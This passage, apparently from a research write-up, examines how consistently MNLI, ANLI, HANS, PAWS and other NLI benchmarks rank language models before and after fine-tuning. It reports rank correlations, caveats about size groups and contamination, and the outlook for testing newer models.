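| MNLI and ANLI | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| MNLI and HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| MNLI and WinoGrande | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Average of all pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |

After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before, and models with more pre-training computation tended to score higher on that factor. This is good evidence that benchmark gains reflect something general.

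Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, too recent for any of the models to have seen. Among models without instruction training, those that predicted this text better before fine-tuning also did better on the benchmarks afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. How well a model predicted Wikipedia text was almost as good a guide to its rank on the adversarial benchmark ANLI (τ = 0.77) as to its rank on the standard benchmark MNLI (τ = 0.80).

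The Pythia models, which differ mainly in size, are the cleanest comparison. Their average τ rose from 0.25 with prompting to 0.88 after fine-tuning.

As in the image surveys, the result is less useful for choosing between similar models, because much of the agreement comes from large differences in size. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ was only 0.28 after fine-tuning, so two benchmarks ranked about 64% of model pairs in the same order. In other size groups, τ ranged from 0.42 to 0.70.

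Each model was fine-tuned on ANLI's own adversarial examples before the ANLI test, so a high τ means that models that learn MNLI well also learn ANLI well when they have its training data. It doesn't show whether a model trained only on MNLI would do well on ANLI. Similarly, in the 2019 PAWS paper, QQP scores predicted PAWS accuracy well only after the models had also trained on PAWS examples.

Zhang and colleagues left out PAWS because its ranking of the models with prompting alone correlated negatively with the rankings from 23 of the 24 other benchmarks. They attribute this to an unusual prompt in the testing software. That may be right, but models that follow the word-overlap shortcut could also produce an odd ranking on PAWS, and testing the models after fine-tuning would have helped distinguish the two explanations. They also left out the adversarially filtered Swag because more than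 a fifth of the models, most of them very small, did not improve on it with fine-tuning.

### HANS, PAWS and ANLI with newer models

ANLI still distinguishes between open models of up to 14 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the ranking of models on ANLI correlated with their rankings on the other benchmarks at an average τ of 0.78, close to MNLI's 0.80. A correlation this high would be very unlikely if the differences between models on ANLI were mostly noise.

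HANS and PAWS were also still difficult for OLMo2, which scored below 70% on both in the 2025 tests by Boglioni and colleagues. Its score differed clearly from the older OPT model's only on PAWS. These scores probably understate OLMo2's ability, because it had only 128 MNLI examples to learn the task from.

None of these models is among the strongest of 2026, so the results don't show whether the three sets still separate the best models. Contamination would complicate testing those models, since all three sets have been public for years. It would be easiest to rule out on HANS, because a program can generate a fresh set by filling the templates with new words. For ANLI, people would have to write and check new examples, and using a current model as the adversary would also make the set harder.
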